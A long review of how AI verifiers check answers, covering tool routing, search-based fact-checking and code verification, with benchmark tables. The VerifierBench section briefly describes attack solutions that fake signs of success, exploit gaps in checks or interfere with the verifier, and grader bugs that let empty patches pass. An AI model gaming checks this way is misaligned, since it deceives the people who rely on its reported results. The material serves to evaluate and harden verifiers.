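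A router can label a task correctly and still choose a poor verifier. The tools helped a great deal on hard programming problems, but on easy ones, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered agreement by up to 9 points. A router that checks only whether an answer contains code would treat hard and easy problems the same way.

Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter to use as it liked, with no routing form to fill in. It did no better than GPT-4o without tools on any of the four datasets, and with one of the two prompts it often failed to give a readable verdict. This comparison removed the instructions for using each tool as well as the form, so the full system's advantage can't be credited to the routing step alone. GPT-4o is also an old model, and later ones are much better at using tools without help.

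### Choosing tools during the check

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) has no separate router, so the verifier chooses its own tools. It judges one answer at a time. It starts without tools by listing what the question gives and asks for, splitting the answer into steps, and checking that the steps are complete and consistent. Then it picks a Python interpreter, a search engine or a symbolic solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements. It uses the result to decide whether to call another tool.

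In one of their examples, the tool caught an error that the first stage of the check had missed. The question asks for the smallest n such that exactly half of the fractions 1/1, 1/2, and so on up to 1/n have decimals that end. GPT-4o counted six such fractions up to 1/10 and answered 10, treating six as half of ten. The verifier then wrote a short program, which returned 12, and rejected the answer.

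GPT-4o served as both generator and verifier in the main experiment. The single-pass check in the table is GPT-4o with a structured prompt and no tools.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Single-pass check: verdicts right | VerifiAgent: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 300 | 93% | 96% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 350 | 75% | 85% |
| FOLIO | Logic | 204 | 75% | 76% |
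| ProverQA | Logic | 300 | 75% | 77% |
| StrategyQA | Commonsense questions | 229 | 78% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | Factual questions that take several steps | 200 | 56% | 61% |
| ReWild | Mixed reasoning | 491 | 76% | 78% |

VerifiAgent did better on every benchmark, though by only a point or two in logic. Much of the improvement came from the tools. Without them, accuracy fell to 75% on MATH, 74% on ProverQA and 78% on StrategyQA, about the same as the single-pass check. The MATH results deserve some caution because the reported precision and recall imply that the two verifiers were given different proportions of correct answers, which should not happen if they judged the same set.

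A verifier's accuracy can hide a high false positive rate. On HotpotQA, VerifiAgent's precision was 56% and its recall (true positive rate) was 92%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The single-pass check accepted more than three-quarters. Access to a search engine helped, but few people would want to rely on the resulting verifier.

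The system's choice of tools was sensible and almost entirely predictable from the benchmark. It used the search engine for every tool call on StrategyQA, the symbolic solver for every one on ProverQA, and Python for 98.6% of those on MATH. A rule that assigned one tool to each benchmark would have made nearly the same choices, so these results support the tools more than they support letting the verifier select them. ReWild, which mixes several kinds of reasoning, is a better test of selection. There the system used Python for 84.5% of calls, the solver for 11.2% and search for 4.3%, and it gained 2 points over the single-pass check. Han and colleagues did not compare this with always using Python.

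In another use of VerifiAgent, the generator kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one or the attempts ran out. On MATH, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.4% to 74.0% with an average of 1.5 attempts, slightly better than the 73.5% from taking the most common of ten answers.

The result changed with a stronger generator. When GPT-4o checked answers from o3-mini, accuracy on MATH rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%, below the 91.1% from taking the most common answer. With o1-mini as the verifier, accuracy reached 91.4%. Both verifiers used the same tools, so the difference came from the model operating them.

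### Routers built on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and smaller models. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a router with more recent models. The system, which scores answers during training, uses GPT-5 to label the type of task and then search a library for a scoring tool whose description fits. If nothing fits, it makes a new tool by finding a suitable reward model online or writing a Python checker.

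A separate test of the routing used about 400 items from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The router took the question, the answers and descriptions of 50 reward models as input, then picked the model it predicted would identify the good answer.

| How the reward model was chosen | Items judged correctly |
|---|---|
| At random | 78.4% |
| Always the best single model | 87.2% |
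| Router: GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| Router: GLM-4.6 | 88.7% |
| Router: GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Best possible choice for each item | 93.5% |

Stronger models made better routers, but the margins were small. Judging by the category scores, GPT-4o as a router got 4 more items right than the best single model, and GPT-5.1 got 13 more. A perfect router would have got 25 more, so GPT-5.1 achieved about half of the possible improvement. The perfect router chooses separately for each item, unlike RewardAgent's oracle, so its score is a true upper limit for the 50 models.

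All 50 were single-pass checks, so this test could not show whether a newer model chooses correctly between searching and running code. The training experiments come closer to testing this. Feng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. They compared their router with hand-written rules for each type of task, which used answer matching for maths and unit tests for code. The router led to a higher average score with both Llama-3.1-8B (41.7 against 33.6) and Qwen3-8B (47.2 against 44.4). Picking tools at random from the same library lowered almost every score.

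The router's advantage over the human rule may come as much from better checkers as from better choices. Feng and colleagues note that the checkers their system wrote included extra test cases and stricter formatting checks. The router also chooses among reward models based only on their developers' descriptions, so a developer who exaggerates a model's abilities could attract items that another model would judge better.

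A router also needs a rule for handling its own malformed output. *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026) uses a 14-billion-parameter model to separate questions whose answers must be derived from those whose answers can be looked up. A question with a numerical answer doesn't necessarily count as mathematical, since a year or a population can be looked up. If the router's output is malformed, the question goes to a larger model that compares the answer with retrieved records. This default is safer because the maths checker never receives any background text that came with the question, so a factual question sent there by mistake would lose its evidence.

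In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose verifiers for individual requirements rather than whole answers. Their system uses gpt-5.6-luna in six roles. One role turns the task into a list of requirements without seeing the answer, so that a flawed answer can't influence the standard it has to meet. For each requirement, another role proposes a check, such as a test, a file inspection, a symbolic calculation, an online lookup or a proof tool. Other roles run the check and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results and can return "unverified" if a necessary check failed, which a router that must always choose a verifier can't do.

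The system was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line. For the 36 tasks whose five recorded attempts included both successes and failures, the system picked a successful attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for an LLM judge that used the same model but only read the record of each attempt. A task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place had succeeded. This somewhat favoured the new system, because having only five possible verdicts produces more ties than fine-grained scoring.

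The same checks also helped an agent while it was working. With them, it solved 11 of 12 research-level maths problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, but it took about ten times as long.

In two of its six misses on Terminal-Bench, the system approved a failed attempt based on evidence that the attempt itself had left behind. In another two, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image model that did not work in the test environment. None of the six was a simple case of picking search when it should have run code.

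## How are factual claims checked, and does searching help?

Most fact-checkers for long answers split the text into small claims and check each one against outside evidence. Suppose a model has written this biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and again in 1911." A typical fact-checker handles it in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single facts. There are four here: her birthplace, her birth year and the two prizes.
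2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "Again in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911".
3. It writes search queries for each fact and collects the results.
4. It reads the results and decides whether they support the fact.
5. A program combines the verdicts. Three of the four facts have support, so the biography scores 75%.

The fourth fact is the hardest to check because a page about Curie's 1911 prize matches nearly every word of the claim, and the verifier has to detect that the prize was for chemistry.

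### FActScore and SAFE

The procedure owes much to *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and two other systems write biographies of 183 people, then paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT put an average of 4.4 facts in a sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it agrees to write. ChatGPT's was 58%. The measure counts every fact equally and ignores omissions, so a short, cautious biography can outscore a full one.

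Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which looks up passages in Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they support each fact. It estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. Its individual verdicts can be wrong more often than that, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average.

A verifier's errors on individual facts don't cancel out when a system has to accept or reject a whole answer. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each. Suppose a system rejects any biography containing a fact that its verifier marks as unsupported, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true facts. If those errors are independent, a biography with 35 facts, all true, has only a 17% chance of being accepted.

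In 2024 Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) applied the same idea with Google Search in place of Wikipedia. According to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts and cost less than a twentieth as much as they did. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. That implies SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any where it made the same mistake as the annotators.

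Some people called SAFE's result superhuman. VentureBeat reported an objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus and noted that the annotators were crowdworkers, so the result did not show that SAFE could match expert fact-checkers. SAFE's figures are now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the procedure have changed.

### Faster versions

SAFE is slow because it treats each fact separately. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls for one fact: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five searches and a final verdict. Searches for related facts also overlap, so a checker may fetch the same page about Curie several times.

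Later systems save work at different steps. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) presents as a correction to treating every statement as checkable. VeriFastScore searches first, then uses an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). FIRE decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again. FaStFact skips the search for claims on which the model is at least 99.5% confident and reads full web pages for the rest, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026).

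Researchers can also leave the searching to a model with a built-in search tool. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon with Google Search to check 5,477 claims that models had made while explaining their judgments. Gemini found support for 95% of them, but this figure measures the claims' accuracy only if Gemini is a reliable checker.

### A better prompt can do most of the work

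Findeis and colleagues built their Evaluation Agent's fact-checking tool on SAFE, dropping only the step that removes irrelevant facts. To test it, they had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt in the LongFact set, then inserted errors into one answer of each pair. The judge had to prefer the answer without the inserted errors.

| Judge | Agreement without tools | Agreement with tools |
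|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

The simple prompt just asks which text is better. The detailed one has GPT-4o write its own answer first and compare the two texts with it. The tools improved on the simple prompt by 18 points, and the detailed prompt improved on it by 15 without any searches.

The two figures with tools are almost equal because the prompt in each row applies only to the fallback judge, which decided about 2% of these pairs. The same tool therefore appears to add either 18 points or 2, depending on which judge it replaces. A fair test of whether searching helps needs a tool-free judge with a decent prompt.

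The test may also favour judges that work from memory, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A judge might do worse on mistakes made by a model of its own kind.

Non-expert human annotators agreed with the labels on 77% of the pairs where they chose an answer. They called a tie on 18% of pairs, and counting each tie as half an agreement lowers the figure to 72%. Checking two long answers for one wrong detail is tedious, so it is not surprising that a program does it better.

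### When searching makes verdicts worse

A system that only has to choose between two answers can save effort by checking just the facts on which they differ. Suppose a second biography of Curie matches the first, except that it puts the 1911 prize in chemistry. RewardAgent's factual verifier would compare them in four steps:

1. A language model lists the factual differences between the answers, which here is the field of the 1911 prize.
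2. It writes a query about each difference.
3. It gathers evidence, either from a search engine or by writing down what it remembers.
4. It reads the evidence with both answers and scores each answer.

The verifier makes one check instead of eight (four for each biography), but it misses any error that both answers share. If both gave Curie's birth year as 1876, it could still choose the better biography, but its choice would not show that either was correct.

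Peng and colleagues compared the two sources of evidence in the third step:

| Model | Evidence | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Memory | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Search | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama3-8B | Memory | 79.3% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama3-8B | Search | 76.0% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

Searching lowered agreement in five of the six comparisons, most of all on JudgeBench with GPT-4o mini. Peng and colleagues plausibly suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could settle many claims from memory, and that their accuracy with added text depended on how that text was presented.

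The type of question probably matters too, because some of JudgeBench's exam questions need calculation and a web search is unlikely to return the worked answer. Only the Llama3-8B version improved with search, by 2 points, and its scores were close to chance with or without it. Its router also often failed to call the right verifier on this benchmark, so the gain is weak evidence that small models benefit from searching.

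Even the 7.5-point loss deserves some caution, because some of the movement in the table may be noise. Changing the evidence source also changed GPT-4o mini's scores on parts of IFBench, which tests constraints such as word limits and has little to do with facts. Agreement fell by 11 points on the easiest pairs and rose by 11 on the middle group.

RewardAgent's factual verifier clearly beat a single scoring call on RM-Bench using only the model's stored knowledge, so the procedure helped even without a search engine. As with LongFact, asking the question in a better way helped more than searching did.

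### When searching helps

Searching helped the same model, GPT-4o mini, a great deal in another test. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a verifier that judges a single short answer. It writes its first query from the question alone, so that a wrong answer can't bias the search. It then summarises the top three results, checks whether they support the answer, identifies what is still missing, and writes a better query. After three rounds it gives a verdict.

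Three human annotators, who could see the reference answers, judged the same responses. Badshah and colleagues measured each model judge's agreement with the annotators' majority verdict using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers without tools, kappa was 0.38 on both AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. With TALE, kappa rose to 0.91 on AmbigQA and 0.70 on HotpotQA. It rose in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

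The tool-free judges were mostly too lenient. GPT-4o mini approved 77% of its own HotpotQA answers when judging from memory, but only 48% when using TALE. This fits the small gains from tool-free checks on knowledge questions.

The contrast with RewardAgent probably comes from differences in the questions. A search for who sang a show's theme song can return the singer's name, but there may be no page that answers a college exam question. The tool-free judge also lacked TALE's repeated rounds of reflection, so TALE's advantage can't be credited to searching alone.

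A fourth round of searching, however, made TALE's verdicts worse for every model tested, possibly because the judge had too much redundant text to read. Some of TALE's other mistakes came from misreading the question or the evidence, or from trusting an early source over a later one that contradicted it.

Searching should matter most for facts that postdate a model's training, since prompting cannot supply them. When asked where that year's EMNLP conference would take place, models gave out-of-date answers, while TALE found the current location, Suzhou. But TALE had trouble with recent events that few websites had covered.

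*FActScore* reports that about 80% of ChatGPT's factual claims were right for the best-known people and 16% for the least-known, and a verifier with similar knowledge would be just as unreliable. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-4-mini, on nine sets of claims. Retrieved evidence raised its score, on a scale to 100, from 63 to 78 for claims about obscure subjects, from 53 to 72 for real-world claims and from 51 to 73 for claims in many languages. On four sets of simple claims generated by rules, the average barely changed (83 without evidence, 82 with it), so a router that sent all nine sets to a search engine would have wasted many of its searches.

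### Tests with newer models

Zheng and colleagues compared FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE, all run with GPT-4.1, on FaStFact-Bench, which has 6,954 claims with human labels. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepted. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and a second one.

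| Checker | Searches per answer | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 61% | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% | 72 |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 62 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 65 |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% | 69 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 61 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3 | 36% | 74 |

Three of the four procedures that added search to GPT-4.1 reduced its false positive rate, the share of unsupported claims it accepted, by 11 to 14 points. The fourth, SAFE, made more than 100 searches per answer and had a slightly higher rate than GPT-4.1 without search. All four lowered macro-F1, which suggests that they rejected more true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 without search accepted fewer unsupported claims than any of them, so upgrading the model reduced these errors more than adding search to GPT-4.1 did. The study did not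 test Opus with search.

These comparisons are rough because each system extracted its own claims, and Zheng and colleagues scored only those whose wording resembled a labelled claim. FActScore's claims often didn't match a labelled one, so its figures cover a different set of claims from GPT-4.1's.

EAVer, which performed best on this benchmark, has its own small router. EAVer groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about the whole group, it gives verdicts from memory. Otherwise, it searches once for the group and keeps a short note of the evidence for later claims. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, Qwen3-8B accepted 90% of unsupported claims.

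Removing the confidence test raised searches from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer on this benchmark, but the false positive rate stayed at 36% and macro-F1 fell by 2 points.

Confidence is an imperfect guide, however. On the second benchmark, EAVer judged 85% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 80% of its low-confidence ones and 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues point out that low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make search queries precise. Searching for a familiar-sounding claim such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which the verifier can easily confuse.

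### Long research reports

AI systems now write long reports that draw on many scientific papers, and these reports are much harder to check than biographies. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training check claims in reports on their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, and about four-fifths of the hidden claims contained a planted error. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

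Huang and colleagues then tested automatic checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, finds and summarises documents, then queries each document for details that the summary may have missed. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. All the checkers in the table except the last used GPT-4.1. The false positive rates are approximate, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

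| Checker | Verdicts right | Supported claims rejected | False positive rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 23% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 20% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | 41% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at once | 76.3% | 11% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at once | 77.9% | 12% | 38% | $0.30 |
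| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 12% | 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 20% | Not given |

About 60% of the claims had support, so a checker that accepted everything would have beaten SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE. These three judge claims from search snippets, the few lines a search engine shows under each result. Evidence for a scientific claim is often spread across a paper, and when the snippets don't contain it, the checkers tend to reject the claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, tends to accept unsupported claims instead, because it treats documents on the right topic as support.

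A snippet isn't enough to detect some errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies, and checking 7 of them required reading a whole Wikipedia page. One biography listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films. The evidence against this was that her page never mentioned *Cleopatra*, and the film's page never mentioned her.

Checking claims ten at a time costs 82% less than checking them one by one and lowers accuracy by 7 points. It also nearly doubles the false positive rate, from 23% to 44%, which matters a great deal to someone who wants the checker to catch errors. But checking claims one by one is expensive, and a report with 300 claims would cost about $350.

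DeepFact-Eval had some advantage in this test. Experts had corrected the benchmark's labels over several rounds by reviewing the verdicts of AI checkers, including DeepFact-Eval. These reviews improved the labels, raising the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims to 90.9%, but they may also have moved the labels towards DeepFact-Eval's judgments. Older benchmarks can understate a checker's accuracy because some of their labels are wrong. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels, but its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% after the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

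Most checks cost far less than a dollar. Checking a short answer with TALE cost about a fifth of a cent and took 27 seconds. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a cost of $149.82 for GPT-5.4 to judge 27,751 medical claims against evidence already retrieved, or about half a cent each. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that an agent can check a whole article for 15 to 20 cents or slightly more, with about two-thirds of that going to the search service.

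### Mistakes made with the evidence in hand

A verdict can be wrong even when the search succeeds. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims using an open model with 9 billion parameters. They first gave it small collections in which almost any search would find the right passage. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Letting the model plan questions or search again took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent improvement.

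The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, even though it had the full evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these 33 cases, the model gave that answer. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but the system's safety rules overturned it. In one case, the model found a sentence refuting the claim that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country. It reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

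Finding evidence became the harder part when the researchers switched to full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. The accuracy of the single-search method fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate methods recovered the loss. A developer using this model would have gained little from adding searches, though a larger model might use them better.

Checkers do better with a narrow, authoritative source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks medical answers against European heart guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted and found 5 wrong. Some of the 100 came from a group that a second judge had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (plausible range 0.7% to 6.7%).

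In all five errors, the verifier had access to the right guidelines but missed small differences in wording or numbers, and none of the claims was invented. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another put a recommendation in too strong a class. The second judge had refuted three of the five claims and marked a fourth as unverifiable, so a second reading of the same evidence would have flagged four of the five without another search.

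## How is code checked, and when does running it help?

A verifier can check a program in four main ways:

1. It can run tests that somebody has already written.
2. It can write new tests for the program and run those.
3. It can explore as an agent, running the program, reading related files and following up anything suspicious.
4. It can read the code without running it.

Running a program shows what it does, so a code verifier, unlike a fact-checker, doesn't depend on finding a reliable source. But somebody still has to choose the inputs and work out the right output for each, and a mistake in either can lead to a wrong verdict.

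### A weak test and an over-strict one

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the distinct values in a list, and a generator writes this:

```python
def distinct(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if not result or x != result[-1]:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The function compares each value only with the last one it kept, so it removes a repeat only when the two copies are next to each other. It correctly turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, but it leaves 3, 1, 3 unchanged.

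Another generator writes `return sorted(set(items))`, which is correct. It turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

| Test | Wrong program | Right program |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 2. The output must be exactly 1, 2. | Accepted | Accepted |
| Input 3, 1, 3. The output must be exactly 3, 1. | Rejected | Rejected |
| Input 3, 1, 3. The output must contain 1 and 3 once each, in any order. | Rejected | Accepted |

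The test in the top row is too weak to catch the bug. The test in the middle row is too strict because the user never asked for the values in their original order. To write the test in the bottom row, a verifier has to choose an input that exposes the bug and recognize that the request doesn't specify an order.

### Existing tests

Existing tests are easy to use, but they accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. In Iyengar's HumanEval results, for example, a test suite accepted many more of the wrong programs from a strong generator than from a weak one.

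SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem, because some of its tests reject working solutions. It contains 500 real software issues, and a fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the project. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this flaw, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* adds that the benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its material in training.

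Good tests can also give wrong verdicts if the software that reads their results has a bug. *VerifierBench* dropped all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks it had planned to include because of grading faults. In 35 of them, the grader counted skipped tests as passes. It also dropped three SWE-bench tasks in which a report with no test results received full credit, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

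### Tests written for one answer

If no tests exist, the verifier has to write its own. In Findeis and colleagues' Evaluation Agent, the code checker sends each answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write unit tests, run code in several steps and draw a conclusion. The judge that picks the better answer receives only that conclusion.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on 310 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks. Each problem came with a correct solution, and they had GPT-4 write solutions to it until one failed. They then asked judges to choose between the correct program and the failing one.

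| Judge | Agreement without tools | Agreement with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

These large gains start from scores well below the 50% that guessing would give. Without tools, agreement ranged from 26% to 42% across the judges tested. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured GPT-4's style, since models tend to prefer text like their own. All the wrong programs came from GPT-4, so this preference would have pushed the judges towards the wrong answer.

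Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting a bias. Rising from 31% to 50%, the level expected from guessing, accounts for 19 points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 40-point gain, and rising from 38% to 50% accounts for 12 of GPT-4o's 34. An unbiased judge might do somewhat better than guessing, so running the code could contribute less than the remaining 21 or 22 points.

Even with tools, the system chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs. This is probably because testing a competition program requires knowing the right output, which can be as hard as solving the problem. A verifier can sometimes avoid this by writing a slow, simple solution and comparing outputs on small inputs. With two candidates, it can also run both on the same inputs. If each input has only one right output, any difference means at least one program is wrong. The Evaluation Agent did not make this comparison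 because it checked each program separately.

The easy problems on which the tools reduced agreement were RewardBench's pairs of short HumanEval programs, with 164 pairs for each of several programming languages. Agreement was already above 97% without the tools, so they could correct at most five pairs per language, while the drop of up to 9 points amounts to about 15 pairs. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise. OpenAI's interpreter is mainly a Python environment, so it may not have helped with the other languages.

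With tools, agreement was close to 90% on the easy problems and just over 70% on the hard ones. Without tools, agreement on the hard problems collapsed. The style bias exaggerates this contrast, but the results still suggest running code for hard problems and leaving easy ones to a judge that only reads the code. A router would need a way to tell hard problems from easy ones. The judge's confidence may be a poor guide, since a judge with a consistent bias can be confidently wrong.

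### Can models write verifiers that others can reuse?

A test written for a single answer only has to handle that answer. When a system uses a verifier to train a model or filter data, the same program may check thousands of attempts, so it has to accept every valid solution, including ones its author never thought of.

VerifierBench tests whether models can write such programs. For each of 222 tasks, a model receives the instructions and environment that it would need to solve the task, but writes a verifier instead. The researchers then run the verifier on hidden solutions from four groups:

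| Group | Cases | Contents | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | The benchmark's own solution to each task | Accept |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Changes in presentation, or other ways to solve the task | Accept |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Unfinished work, near misses and fixes that break something else | Reject |
| Attacks | 798 | Solutions that exploit gaps in the checks, fake signs of success or interfere with the verifier | Reject |

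Across 19 models, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. Only 47 of the tasks involve changes to code, all from SWE-bench Verified. The others check an agent's tool calls or the state in which it leaves a simulated environment. On the code tasks, the models' verifiers accepted an average of 40.2% of valid solutions and rejected 90.6% of invalid ones, but the models varied widely:

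| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid fixes accepted | Invalid fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6-astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |

The right-hand column overstates the weaker models' ability, because a program that rejects everything would score 100%. GPT-5.1's verifiers rejected most of the invalid fixes but never accepted a valid one. 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the attacks on code tasks, which is weak evidence of skill for the same reason.

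Many verifiers rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. For each of the nine models with detailed records, these verifiers made between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections. In a separate run, GPT-6-astra's verifiers accepted all the valid solutions on 123 of the 222 tasks, some on 23, and none on 76.

This makes retries less useful than you would expect from the average rates, because a verifier that rejects everything will reject a correct answer on every attempt.

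The researchers examined 16 faulty verifiers written by GPT-6-astra to find out why they failed. One, for a bug in the web framework Django, rejected any patch that changed a file called `__init__.py`, although the task had no such rule and all four valid patches changed one. GPT-6-astra had tested the verifier only with a patch to a different file, so the test passed despite the mistake.

For seven of the other verifiers, the model's own tests also used only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For the remaining eight, the model never saw a correct solution pass before it submitted the verifier. The researchers chose these 16 verifiers because they had failed, so this sample doesn't show how common each mistake is.

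Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort improved its combined score on code tasks by only 3.8 points in one agent program and 1.4 in another. The combined score adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Scores sometimes differed more between agent programs. Over all 222 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54 in the program that every model used and 66 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. GPT-5.6-sol scored 53 in the shared program and 26 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reasoning settings also differed between the programs, so these differences can't be attributed to the programs alone.

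A developer who has one correct solution can catch many of these failures by running the new verifier on it. If the verifier rejects the solution, the verifier is broken. The researchers also recommend trying solutions that differ in ways the task permits, though they did not test how much this helps.

### Exploring a codebase

A change to one file can break another, and the existing tests may not cover the broken code. An agent can look for such problems by reading the surrounding code and running whatever seems relevant.

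*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. The model did significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, which suggests the comments were useful but doesn't show how many bugs the model missed. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, which could be a weakness because similar models tend to accept each other's mistakes.

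Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench test compares running and reading more directly, because both methods used the same recent model. Agents that ran their own checks picked a successful attempt more often than the judge that only read the records.

### Reading without running

A model can check code by reading it, without a test environment, but it can misjudge even short functions. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash whether a short C++ function could read past the end of a piece of text. The function takes a starting position, and its loop reads the character there before checking that the position is inside the text, so a starting position beyond the end makes it read memory that it shouldn't. The models answered correctly in some runs, but in several others they identified the length check and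 wrongly classified the function as safe.

Running the function might not have exposed the problem. Ordinary test inputs would start inside the text, and a program that reads slightly too far doesn't always crash.

Models that judge by reading also tend to accept faulty work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models judged whether each comment was valid, and human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

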